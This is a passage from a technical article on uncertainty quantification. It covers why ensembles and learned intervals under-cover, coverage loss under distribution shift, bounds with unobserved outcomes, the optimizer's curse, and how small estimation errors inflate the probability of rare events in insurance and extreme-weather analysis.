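Adding members shrinks only the second term. Suppose B is 3 mm and the standard deviation of V is 1 mm. The average of ten members is then off by about 3 mm, and the band extends only about 2 mm on either side of it, so the band almost never contains the true value. With a thousand members, the average and the band would be nearly the same.

Shared bias can come from a network design that cannot represent the true relationship, a training method that favours overly smooth curves, or a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Networks trained on the same unrepresentative sample make much the same mistake. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, describe the omission in Bayesian terms, showing that an ensemble of best-fitting networks is equivalent to Bayesian averaging with a prior that puts all its weight on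 those networks. Parameter values that fit the data almost as well get no weight.

Ensembles often also include a learned variance for each member, as Zhan and colleagues' did. But their single networks had almost no predicted variance, so the ensemble's width must have come mostly from disagreement between members. That would explain why more data sometimes lowered coverage in the table. Members should agree more when they have more data, but the noise in the outcomes doesn't shrink. On the synthetic data, the average width fell from 0.64 to 0.44 as the training set grew from 30 to 500 examples.

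### The bumper-beam test

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) provides a clear case of shared bias. Crash simulations are slow, so engineers train networks to imitate them. Chavare ran 90 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying the thickness of two parts, and used 85 for training and five for testing. Chavare tested the networks on the movement of one point on the beam's front face at 101 moments during the crash. The data had no measurement noise because the networks were meant to reproduce the simulator's own output.

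The ten-member ensemble was accurate, with an average error of 2.89% across its members. Its bands, two standard deviations either way, should have covered about 95% of the moments, but they covered 42%:

| Test run | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width | Dropout coverage | Dropout band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2.4 mm | 100% | 14.5 mm |
| 37 | 6% | 3.7 mm | 100% | 14.3 mm |
| 83 | 65% | 10.0 mm | 100% | 15.3 mm |
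| 5 | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 12.6 mm |
| 33 | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 14.1 mm |

On run 16, the band extended only about 1.2 mm either way, while the beam's peak movement was around 180 mm, so an error of less than 1% of that peak was enough to put the true value outside the band. All the well-trained networks erred in the same direction. Runs 5, 33 and 83 had better coverage because one of the ten networks had trained badly, with an error of 6.69% against about 2.5% for the others, and its poor predictions widened the bands.

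Chavare also trained a single network with a version of dropout that learns the dropout rates during training. Its error was 4.50%, and its bands covered every moment of all five runs. Chavare calls these bands well calibrated, but 100% coverage could equally mean that they are too wide. Errors at neighbouring moments of a crash are closely related, so the 505 comparisons are closer to five independent observations. That is enough to show that an accurate ensemble can have badly overconfident bands, but not to rank the two methods.

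Zhan and colleagues found that whether dropout or ensembles performed better depended on the dataset and the number of training examples. They compared the two using a score that rewards forecasts for being both narrow and close to the outcome. On the synthetic data, the probability that dropout was truly better was 1% with 30 training examples and almost 100% with 50. On the building data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble was ahead at every size. A better score did not always mean better coverage. With 200 examples from the building data, the ensemble scored better but covered only 81% of outcomes, while dropout covered 92%.

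### When networks do cover well

Shared bias reduces coverage less when the interval also includes a learned variance. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and every member predicts too low by 1 over a wide region. If the networks are not flexible enough to fit the noise, the average squared residual there is 1 + 1² = 2, and the learned variance will be about 2. The resulting 90% interval covers about 91% of new outcomes, whereas an interval with the correct noise variance of 1 would cover 74%. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, found bias being counted as noise in a simulated example, where an ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

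The total number of misses may then be about right, but nearly all of them fall on one side. In this example, 9% of outcomes exceed an upper limit that only 5% should exceed. Anyone using that limit to plan for floods or losses would still underestimate the risk.

Chavare's ensemble had no learned variance, so its bands could not compensate for the error its networks shared. Ensembles also do better when most of the error comes from differences between training runs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that these differences appeared to be the largest part of epistemic uncertainty in its experiments, and offers this as the reason ensembles succeed. Chavare's problem had only two varying inputs, and nine of the ten networks converged to almost the same solution, so there was little difference between runs to measure.

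Plain ensembles do well in larger tests on familiar kinds of data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ensembles of approximately Bayesian networks on image, text and molecular data. With ten or twenty members, the plain ensembles ranked best on average, both in the probability they gave to the true outcomes and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The Bayesian versions did slightly better on unfamiliar data. These rankings are only relative, so even the best of the five methods may cover too little.

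Letting the members' weights in the average differ can also reduce shared bias. If one network is too high by 3 and another by 1, their plain average is too high by 2, but weights of −0.5 and 1.5, respectively, remove the error. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, fit such weights to data and base their intervals on the uncertainty in the weights. They estimated a density ratio, which is how many times more probable a data point is under one distribution than under another. In a simulated problem with a known answer, their intervals under-covered with two or four networks but reached nominal coverage with 16, as the combined model became flexible enough to represent the true ratio.

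They also used 16 networks to estimate what share of a mixed sample came from each distribution. Intervals from fitted weights had close to nominal coverage, while those from equal weights covered too little on average at all six shares tested. The comparison is not quite fair, because the equal-weight intervals left out the uncertainty in the density ratio. Adding networks does not always help, because the formula for the intervals assumes far more data points than networks and can fail in very large ensembles.

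Bayesian models can come close to the nominal level too, or exceed it. *TabReliBench* (2026) compared methods on 81 regression datasets at nominal levels from 80% to 95%. Intervals from RealMLP, a conventional neural network, were generally too narrow. BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees, increasingly over-covered as the nominal level fell.

In *NAE, Statistically*, Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026) tested a network in which only the last layer was Bayesian. They trained it on 500,000 points to estimate a known two-dimensional probability density with two peaks. Its intervals under-covered only slightly, but it had far more data for its task than the networks in Zhan and colleagues' study. The intervals were best calibrated around the peaks and became too narrow toward the corners, where there were few training points.

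## What happens when the cases that matter are not a random draw from the data?

The new cases discussed so far have mostly come from the same population as the training data, and intervals still covered too little. The cases that matter for risk are often not a random draw from that population. A power company needs a forecast for a heatwave hotter than any in its records. A lender has no repayment data on the applicants it turned away. A manager who funds the most promising of a hundred projects may be picking the one whose estimate is most inflated by chance. Intervals that did well on held-out data can fail badly in all three situations.

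### A different mix of cases

Sometimes the share of cases in each group changes, but nothing changes within the groups. In the earlier two-group example, coverage was 99% in the common group and 9% in the rare one. If the rare group's share of cases rises from 10% to 30%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 9% = 72%.

Statisticians call this covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It affects overall coverage only if coverage already varied across inputs, and it can raise coverage as well as lower it. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the standard deviation of the outcome grows from 1 to 2 as an input *x* goes from 0 to 1. When *x* is spread evenly, a fixed interval of ±2.51 covers 90% of outcomes. When new cases lean toward low *x*, the same interval covers 94.6%. If they were all close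 to *x* = 1, it would cover only about 79%.

A forecaster could guard against such changes by requiring correct coverage in many groups at once, but this takes a lot of data. In *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can guarantee that the worst coverage error over a family of groups shrinks faster than √(d/n), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* measures how rich the family is. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data.

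### Coverage before and after a shift

No amount of reweighting helps when the new inputs lie outside the old range. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how much coverage 12 methods lose in such cases. They used seven engineering datasets and 95% intervals, and tuned every method only on data from the original conditions. Under the mild shift, new cases leaned toward one end of the familiar range. Under the severe shift, five datasets moved outside that range, for example to concrete older than any training specimen or to the hottest quarter of a power plant's hours. In the other two, the relation between inputs and outcome changed. Average coverage for seven of the methods, in percent, was:

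| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 |
| Dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 |
| Variational inference | 96 | 90 | 81 | 54 |
| Quantile regression network | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 |
| Tree-based quantile regression with split conformal | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 |
| Boosted trees with learned variance | 88 | 81 | 72 | 40 |
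| Gaussian process with split conformal | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 |

The networks did much better under familiar conditions than Zhan and colleagues' networks did, perhaps because of the tuning, but they still got worse under the severe shift. The improvements from tuning on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with the improvements on the shifted data.

The methods failed for different reasons. Tree-based models predict a constant outside the range of their training data. On a dataset of building designs, two of them predicted a heating load of 22.8 for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for the 25% glazing in their training data. The true average was 25.4, and tree-based intervals covered between 2% and 4% of outcomes. Split conformal prediction couldn't fix this because it calculated how much to widen the intervals from data where the predictions were still accurate.

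The deep ensemble followed the trend better, predicting 24.5. Across datasets, its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but still not wide enough. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, can avoid this problem, but its intervals can become very wide. With one common setting, it covered every severely shifted case in a ship-engine dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes.

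Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets with inputs outside the training range, and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. These averages exclude a twelfth method, which reweights held-out errors toward the new inputs and gave no interval for 85% of severely shifted cases.

A change in the relation between inputs and output did less damage than inputs outside the old range, but it is harder to notice. An engineer can see that today is hotter than any day in the records, but a changed relation can leave the inputs within their usual range. In one of the two datasets, a model estimated carbon monoxide levels from the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor. Winter and ageing changed how the sensor responded, yet at most 1.6% of the new readings were outside the old range on any one input. The Gaussian process's intervals contained the true level in at least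 93% of held-out hours from before December, so tests on those months could not reveal the later drop to between 69% and 74% in each month from December to March.

Even a random test split can hide a shift. Lawal and colleagues studied jet engines with many readings each. Calibrating on random readings, rather than on whole engines the model hadn't seen, lowered one method's coverage on new engines from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst group, because new readings are easy to predict when the model has already seen the engine. Holding out an entire data source can be a much harder test. In *SteelAgent* (2026), which predicts the strength of steel, 90% intervals covered fewer than four in ten outcomes from a source left out of training, a shortfall of 52.4 points.

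### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A hospital may not learn what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care. The missing outcomes can include the worst ones, and collecting more data in the same way won't reveal them.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines what such data can establish about expected shortfall. The loss is a prediction error, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). The data show how common each type of applicant is, how often each type gets a loan, and how often borrowers of each type default, but not how often the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

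Without a further assumption, the data may not even show which of two models is better. Suppose a lender observes the outcomes of a quarter of all cases, and half of those observed are defaults. One model always predicts repayment, the other always predicts default, and each has a loss of 1 when it is wrong. The models do equally well on the observed cases. If all the hidden cases are repayments, the average loss in the worst half of the population is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second, and these figures swap if all the hidden cases are defaults.

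Mansouri therefore assumes a limit on how different the hidden cases can be. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For applicants with the same recorded features, the odds of default in the hidden group are assumed to be between 1/Γ and Γ (gamma) times the odds in the observed group. With Γ = 1, the two groups default equally often. The user has to choose Γ from knowledge of the setting, because it can't be estimated from the observed data.

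One of the paper's worked cases fits a lender well. A model gives every applicant a 20% chance of default, so its squared error is 0.04 for those who repay and 0.64 for those who default. Half the applicants receive loans, and a third of these borrowers default, which means odds of 0.5. With Γ = 2, the odds for rejected applicants lie between 0.25 and 1, so their default rate is between 20% and 50%. The rate for all applicants is then between 27% and 42%. All the defaulters fall in the worst half of cases, where they make up between 53% and 83%, and the average loss there is:

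lowest: 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.36

highest: 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.54

The granted loans alone would give 0.44. These bounds are the tightest possible, because every value between them fits both the data and the assumption. In simulated populations, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases shrank the average width of the guaranteed range from 0.614 to 0.147. About 0.095 of that width came from the hidden outcomes and didn't shrink.

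Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 loan applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. The estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases was:

| Model | Granted loans only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |
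| Logistic regression with extra weight on defaults | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |

The model with extra weight on defaults looks clearly best on granted loans but worst for all applicants, at least with Γ = 1. The granted loans overstate the tail loss of the boosted trees, so selection doesn't always hide risk. These numbers are weakly supported, because about 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660 and none of them got a loan. Their default rates are pure extrapolation, and their exclusion violates the theory's requirement that every type of applicant have some chance of a loan.

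A firmer test used only the 53,367 known outcomes. In each of 20 trials, Mansouri hid a different random selection of about 55% of them, drawn so that the odds of default were three times as high among hidden cases. With the correct Γ of 3, the estimated bounds contained the true tail loss in 11 to 14 trials, depending on the model and the tail level. Widening the bounds to allow for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20. When the assumed Γ was below 2, the unwidened bounds never contained the true tail loss.

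The bounds were wide for the worst 10% of cases (0.33 to 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) but narrow for the worst 5% (0.07 to 0.11), even though there is less data further into the tail. A likely reason is that the default rate could be as low as about 6% under the assumption. At that rate, defaulters would still fill the worst 5% of cases but not the worst 10%.

A valid range may also be too wide to settle a decision. With Γ = 3, the bounds ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models by their worst 5%, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. For the worst 10%, they left all 60 undecided. Assuming Γ = 1 gave a ranking for all 120 pairs, but 16 were wrong. Collecting missing outcomes narrows the range more when they are chosen for their effect on the bounds. Recovering the 16% of hidden outcomes that most affected the bounds removed a median of 61% of the remaining range at a fixed loss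 threshold, while recovering a random 16% removed 16%.

### The optimizer's curse

An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong for the option someone chooses because of it. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler showed in 2006 that estimates of selected options are biased upward, and named this bias the optimizer's curse.

Suppose there are 100 options, all with a true value of 0. Each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard error of 1, and a correct 95% interval that extends 1.96 on either side of the estimate. On average, 95 of the intervals contain the true value, and two or three lie entirely above it. The highest estimate averages about 2.5. Its interval contains 0 only if no estimate exceeds 1.96, which has a probability of 0.975^100, or about 8%. With 10 options, the highest estimate averages 1.5 and its interval contains the true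 value 78% of the time. With 1,000 options, it averages 3.2 and its interval almost never contains the true value.

The bias doesn't depend on the options being equal. In any dataset, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Averaged over datasets, the highest estimate is therefore at least the true value of the best option, which is at least the true value of the chosen option. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives a similar short proof for decisions that minimize an estimated cost, where the estimate for the chosen option is too low.

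The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If those values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.8 instead of 2.5, since the winner usually ranks first because its true value is high.

Learning a decision from data also adds a tail risk that does not come from optimistic estimates. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, call it the sample-risk premium. Suppose action A always loses 10, while action B loses 20 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. For both actions, the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes is 10. Now suppose a firm has many branches, and their local data lead half of them to choose A and half B. Across the firm, 2.5% of outcomes are losses of 20 and half are losses of 10. The average loss in the firm's worst 10% of outcomes is therefore 12.5, a quarter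 higher than at any single branch, even though every branch chose equally well. In Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, this premium made up between 74% and 97% of the extra tail risk compared with a decision-maker who knew the true distribution.

### Policies chosen for a low estimated tail loss

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards and costs that follow them. Part of the program, the critic, estimates the future reward or cost of each action, and the policy favours actions with good estimates, so the curse can arise at every step. Critics also learn partly from their own estimates, because the training target for an action is its immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what the policy would do next. If the policy picks the action with the lowest of several noisy estimates, the target is too low, and the error passes back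 to earlier steps. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 episodes and reports that the estimates are too low particularly where the policy violates its safety limit, so unsafe actions look safe. The comparison covered average cost and did not test estimates of the tail.

Choosing the lowest of many estimates should understate tail losses more than average losses, because tail estimates use fewer observations. Suppose 100 policies all have exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, and a developer runs each for 1,000 episodes. The lowest estimated average loss will be about 0.92, which is 8% too low. The true expected shortfall at the 99% level is 5.6, but each estimate of it depends on just the ten worst episodes. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 4.6, or 18% too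 low. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) sets out to reduce this scarcity of tail observations.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit a generalized Pareto distribution to all losses above a lower threshold, so that the estimate uses more episodes. In a test on financial hedging, policies trained this way had smaller losses in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the plain average of the worst cases. A less noisy estimate should also weaken the curse, if the fitted tail has the right shape.

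Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared learned estimates of risk with actual outcomes. Prasad trained 33 programs on simplified versions of three Atari games, using three algorithms that predict the whole distribution of future reward. Prasad looked for states in which a program's estimates implied that its two best actions differed in risk, then restarted the game from those states and played out each action 2,000 times. The simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest estimated differences, depending on the game and the algorithm. Estimated and true differences were almost uncorrelated.

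To see whether this mattered for decisions, Prasad let one algorithm choose the action with the better estimated average over its worst 10% of outcomes, and compared it with a rule that looked only at average reward. Extra tail loss is how much worse the chosen action's true tail was than that of the safer action:

| Game | Safer action chosen, by estimated tail | Safer action chosen, by average reward | Extra tail loss, by estimated tail | Extra tail loss, by average reward |
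|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The tail estimates helped a great deal in one game and hurt in another, and Prasad found no way to tell in advance which would happen. The comparison covers only 27 to 35 states per game. The test itself seems sound. In a simple game with known gambles, the learned estimates were nearly always right about which action was safer, and the test confirmed them in 97% of the states it examined.

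Prasad attributes the concentration of false claims to ranking states by claimed risk, which selects the largest errors. Training a program to favour good estimated tails didn't help, and simulations then refuted between 88% and 98% of its strongest claims. But the experiment tests differences in risk between actions, so it doesn't show that the programs' overall estimates of tail loss were too low.

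Large errors in those estimates needn't lead to equally large losses, because a policy needs only a roughly correct ranking of actions. A safety case, however, requires an accurate estimate. In a small task in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best policy's worst 10% of returns average −18.50. One critic, with a tail error of 1.3, led to that policy in all six runs. Another, with a tail error of about 48, never did, but its policies still achieved −20.08.

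Even without a misleading estimate, the worst outcomes can far exceed a safety limit that applies only to the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested standard safe-learning methods, which limit only average cost, on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One method had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

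### Shrinkage, pessimism and fresh data

Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward the average of all of them. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the right factor is:

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

When the two variances are equal, the factor is one half. With 100 options and both variances equal to 1, the highest estimate averages 3.5, and halving it gives 1.8, the chosen option's average true value. If all the options have the same true value, the factor is zero and the apparent winner loses its whole advantage. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the factor from the spread of the estimates.

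Shrinkage treats an exceptional option as probably lucky or unlucky. This is a serious problem with tail losses, because it lowers the estimated loss for an option that really is much more dangerous than the rest. *Valuing Winners* also shows that the best correction depends on which of three possible aims the decision-maker has.

Pessimistic value estimates are common in reinforcement learning. One version trains two critics and uses the less favourable estimate, which for a tail loss is the higher one. Suppose two critics with independent errors score each of the 100 equal options, and the program keeps the lower score for each. The winner's score now averages about 1.4 instead of 2.5, which is still too high, and as a side effect a typical option's score averages 0.56 too low. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this side effect: with the minimum of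 two critics as the training target, every critic it tested was biased on average relative to simulated returns. If the critics share an error, as the members of an ensemble often do, taking the lower score does not remove it.

Pessimism is most useful when a program learns from a fixed set of past data and can't test actions for itself. Its policy may then favour actions that are rare in the data, where estimates are least reliable, and the program can't find out that it has overestimated them. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counters this by using actions with lower uncertainty to update the estimates. However, the program may then pass over good actions only because they are unfamiliar. Heavier penalties on risk can also make a policy useless. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized estimated tail cost more strongly on a navigation task, the policies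 almost stopped earning reward, yet the cost in their worst 10% of episodes was still more than five times the limit. On simulated walking and running tasks, similar penalties brought the tail cost within the limit without ruining performance.

The cleanest remedy is to collect fresh data on the chosen option. In the example with 100 options, an independent estimate of the winner averages 0, and its 95% interval covers the truth 95% of the time. The fresh data must include actual outcomes, because predictions from another model aren't enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed how research papers evaluate the policies they propose and found that most rely on a model's predictions of what would have happened. Fitting one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it can still produce gains that don't exist, since both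 models may be wrong in the same way. More than a third of the papers argued that their gains were stable across resampled versions of the data, but resampling repeats any chance errors in the original data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead keeps the test outcomes hidden while choosing the policy, then reweights them to estimate how the policy would have done.

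Data set aside to evaluate the chosen policy can't also help choose it, and a tail estimate needs a lot of data. A thousand fresh episodes contain only about ten beyond the 99% level, and in medicine or finance each one may involve a real patient or a real loss. The data also give an unbiased test of only one choice. If the chosen policy fails and the developer tries other policies on the same episodes until one passes, the estimate for that policy is again biased in its favor.

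## How much does a small shortfall distort the estimated risk of a rare event?

Fresh data seldom include outcomes far into the tail, so analysts usually fit a distribution to ordinary outcomes and use it to estimate the probability of rare ones. An error that hardly shows at the 5% level can become very large further into the tail.

Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a model has the right mean but estimates the standard deviation as 0.8. The true limit that outcomes exceed 5% of the time is 1.645 above the mean. The model puts this limit only 0.8 × 1.645 = 1.316 above the mean, and outcomes exceed that 9.4% of the time. In a check of 100 forecasts, about nine outcomes would exceed the predicted limit instead of five. A perfect model would have nine or more such misses about one time in sixteen, so the check might well not reveal the error.

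The limit for a 1-in-1,000 event should be 3.09, but the model sets it at 2.47, so outcomes exceed it 6.7 times as often as they should. For a one-in-a-million event, the model sets the limit at 3.80 instead of 4.75, and outcomes exceed it about 70 times as often as they should.

A rough formula shows where this growth comes from. Far from the centre, the chance that a normal outcome exceeds z standard deviations is close to the density at z divided by z, and the density is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Moving the limit from z to 0.8z therefore multiplies the chance by about:

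1.25 × exp(0.18 × z²)

This gives 7.0 for the 1-in-1,000 limit and 73 for the one-in-a-million limit, both close to the exact figures. The spread is off by 20% at every level, but the effect on the probability grows with the square of the distance.

### Different errors with the same miss rate

Many losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution. In a Pareto distribution whose smallest loss is 1, the chance of a loss above x is x^(−1/index), so a higher index means a heavier tail. Suppose the true index is 0.5 and a model estimates 0.4. Under the model, the loss that is exceeded with chance p is p^(−0.4). The true chance of exceeding that loss is p^0.8, which is p^(−0.2) times the intended chance.

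The table compares this error with the one in the normal example, and with a third model that has the right spread but puts the mean 0.33 standard deviations too low. It shows how many times too often outcomes pass each limit:

| Intended chance | Normal, spread 20% too low | Pareto, index 0.4 instead of 0.5 | Normal, mean too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
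| 1 in 1,000 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 1 in a million | 72 | 16 | 4.8 |

All three models miss between 9% and 10% of outcomes, so a coverage check at the 5% level could not distinguish these models. At the one-in-a-million level, however, their errors differ by a factor of 15. Correcting a model's estimate of a very rare event therefore requires knowing what kind of error the model makes, as well as how badly it covers ordinary cases.

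These factors apply to limits that an analyst sets from the model. If the threshold already exists, such as the height of an old dam, the model gives the wrong probability of exceeding it, and the factor is larger. In the normal example with too little spread, a water level with a true 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is 3.09 / 0.8 = 3.86 of the model's standard deviations above the mean, so the model gives a chance of about 1 in 18,000. For a level with a true chance of one in a million, the model gives about 1 in 700 million.

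### Why expected shortfall can look much better

In the same normal example, the model's expected shortfall, measured from the mean, is only 20% too low. At the 99.9% level, the true figure is 3.37 and the model's is 2.69. The error is 20% at every other level too, because the model has the right shape but shrinks every distance from the mean by a fifth. The probability of exceeding a given distance, however, falls faster and faster in the normal tail as that distance grows.

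Which error matters depends on the decision. If a wall either holds or fails, its owner cares about the probability of failure. If an insurer pays the part of each loss above the model's 1-in-1,000 limit, its average payout is about ten times what the model predicts, because losses exceed the limit more often than predicted and by larger amounts.

With the Pareto tail, the model also underestimates expected shortfall. At the 99.9% level, the true value is 63 times the smallest loss, but the model gives 26 times, which is 58% too low. At the one-in-a-million level, its estimate is 79% too low. An error in the index changes the shape of the tail, so the error in the size of losses grows further out. We should therefore expect a modest error in expected shortfall only when the tail is light and the model has its shape right.

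### Unbiased estimates do not solve the problem

As in quantile regression, overestimates and underestimates of the spread don't cancel, because lowering a limit lets more outcomes past than raising it by the same amount keeps out. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1, but half the analysts estimate it at 0.8 and the other half at 1.2. Outcomes pass the first group's 1-in-1,000 limits 6.7 times in 1,000 and the second group's about 0.1 times in 1,000. The average is 3.4 in 1,000, even though the average estimate of the standard deviation is correct.

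*Failure probability under parameter uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) calculates the size of this effect for several common distributions. Its main example is an insurer that holds capital against next year's loss and fails if the loss exceeds that capital. The insurer uses a plug-in estimate, fitting a distribution to *n* past losses and treating the fitted parameters as the true ones.

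The simplest case is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of a loss above y is exp(−y/mean). To survive with probability p, the insurer needs capital of k times the true mean, where k = ln(1/(1 − p)), or 6.91 for p = 0.999. The insurer doesn't know the true mean, so it holds k times the average of its past losses, which is an unbiased estimate of the capital it needs.

Set the true mean to 1, which only fixes the unit of money. Given past losses X₁ to Xₙ, the chance of failure is:

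exp(−k × (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n)

This is a product of *n* factors of the form exp(−kX/n), one for each past loss. The losses are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. For an exponential loss with mean 1, each of those averages is 1/(1 + k/n). The average chance of failure is therefore:

[1 + ln(1/(1 − p))/n]^(−n)

With 20 past losses and p = 0.999, this is 1.345^(−20) = 0.00265, more than two and a half times the intended 0.001. The formula doesn't include the true mean, so the insurer can calculate the effect without knowing it. As the number of past losses grows, the result approaches the intended 1 − p.

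For large samples, the relative excess is about k²/(2n). This agrees with *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), which states that the coverage error of a plug-in limit usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To keep the excess to 10%, the insurer needs about 240 past losses at the 1-in-1,000 level and about 950 at the one-in-a-million level. Even the larger number is far below a million, but only because the insurer already knows that the losses are exponential.

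With normal losses, the insurer has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation, and it holds the estimated mean plus z estimated standard deviations. The difference between the next loss and the estimated mean has a variance of 1 + 1/n times the true variance. The estimated standard deviation is random too. Dividing the difference by it gives, after rescaling, a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With T for its distribution function, the probability of survival is:

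T(√((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × z)

For 20 losses and p = 0.999, the value in the brackets is 2.94 instead of 3.09, and the chance of failure is 0.0042. Gerrard and Tsanakas use the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which makes the data most probable but is slightly too low on average. Correcting this bias helps only a little, and the insurer would still fail roughly three and a half times as often as intended.

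Their results for several sample sizes were:

| Distribution | Intended chance of failure | 10 losses | 20 losses | 50 losses | 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or Pareto | 0.01 | 0.0226 | 0.0159 | 0.0122 | 0.0111 |
| Normal or log-normal | 0.01 | 0.0323 | 0.0197 | 0.0135 | 0.0117 |
| Weibull | 0.01 | 0.0531 | 0.0237 | 0.0146 | 0.0124 |
| Exponential or Pareto | 0.001 | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |
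| Normal or log-normal | 0.001 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
| Weibull | 0.001 | 0.0324 | 0.0075 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

Insurers often use the Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, because its tail can be light or moderately heavy. Its figure for ten losses depends heavily on the fitting method, and fell from 0.0324 to 0.0129 with a method based on weighted averages of the sorted losses.

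### Why light and heavy tails can suffer equally

The exponential distribution has a light tail and the Pareto a heavy one, but they share a row in the table because the logarithm of a Pareto loss is exponentially distributed. An insurer with Pareto losses could fit an exponential distribution to their logarithms, find its limit and convert that limit back into money. With maximum likelihood, this gives the same limit as fitting a Pareto distribution directly. A new loss exceeds the limit exactly when its logarithm exceeds the limit's logarithm, so the failure probability is the same for both distributions. The normal and log-normal distributions are related in the same way.

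So the earlier Pareto example is also an exponential example in which the estimated mean is 20% too low. An estimate of that mean from 25 losses is typically off by 20%.

The failure probability seems to depend more on the number of unknown parameters than on how heavy the tail is. When Gerrard and Tsanakas assumed that the mean of the normal distribution was known, the failure probability with 20 losses fell from 0.0042 to 0.0029, close to the figure for the exponential distribution. The consequences of a failure still differ, since a loss can exceed a Pareto limit by a very large amount.

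### When the shape of the tail is also unknown

In each of those distributions, the analyst knows the general shape of the tail or can reduce the problem to location and scale. The standard models for extremes also have a shape parameter, which determines whether the tail is heavy, light, or has an upper limit. One such model is the generalized extreme value distribution, which describes maxima such as the highest temperature of each year.

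*Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) tested this model on simulated 50-year records. A yearly maximum should exceed the 200-year level with a 1 in 200 chance. Maxima exceeded the plug-in estimate of this level about once in 89 years, or 2.24 times as often as they should. When the data and the model were both normal, the factor was 1.48.

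Shorter records distort the estimated risk much more. Jewson (2025), in *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts*, found that with 10 years of heavy-tailed maxima, events given a 1 in 500 chance happened more than 25 times as often as estimated.

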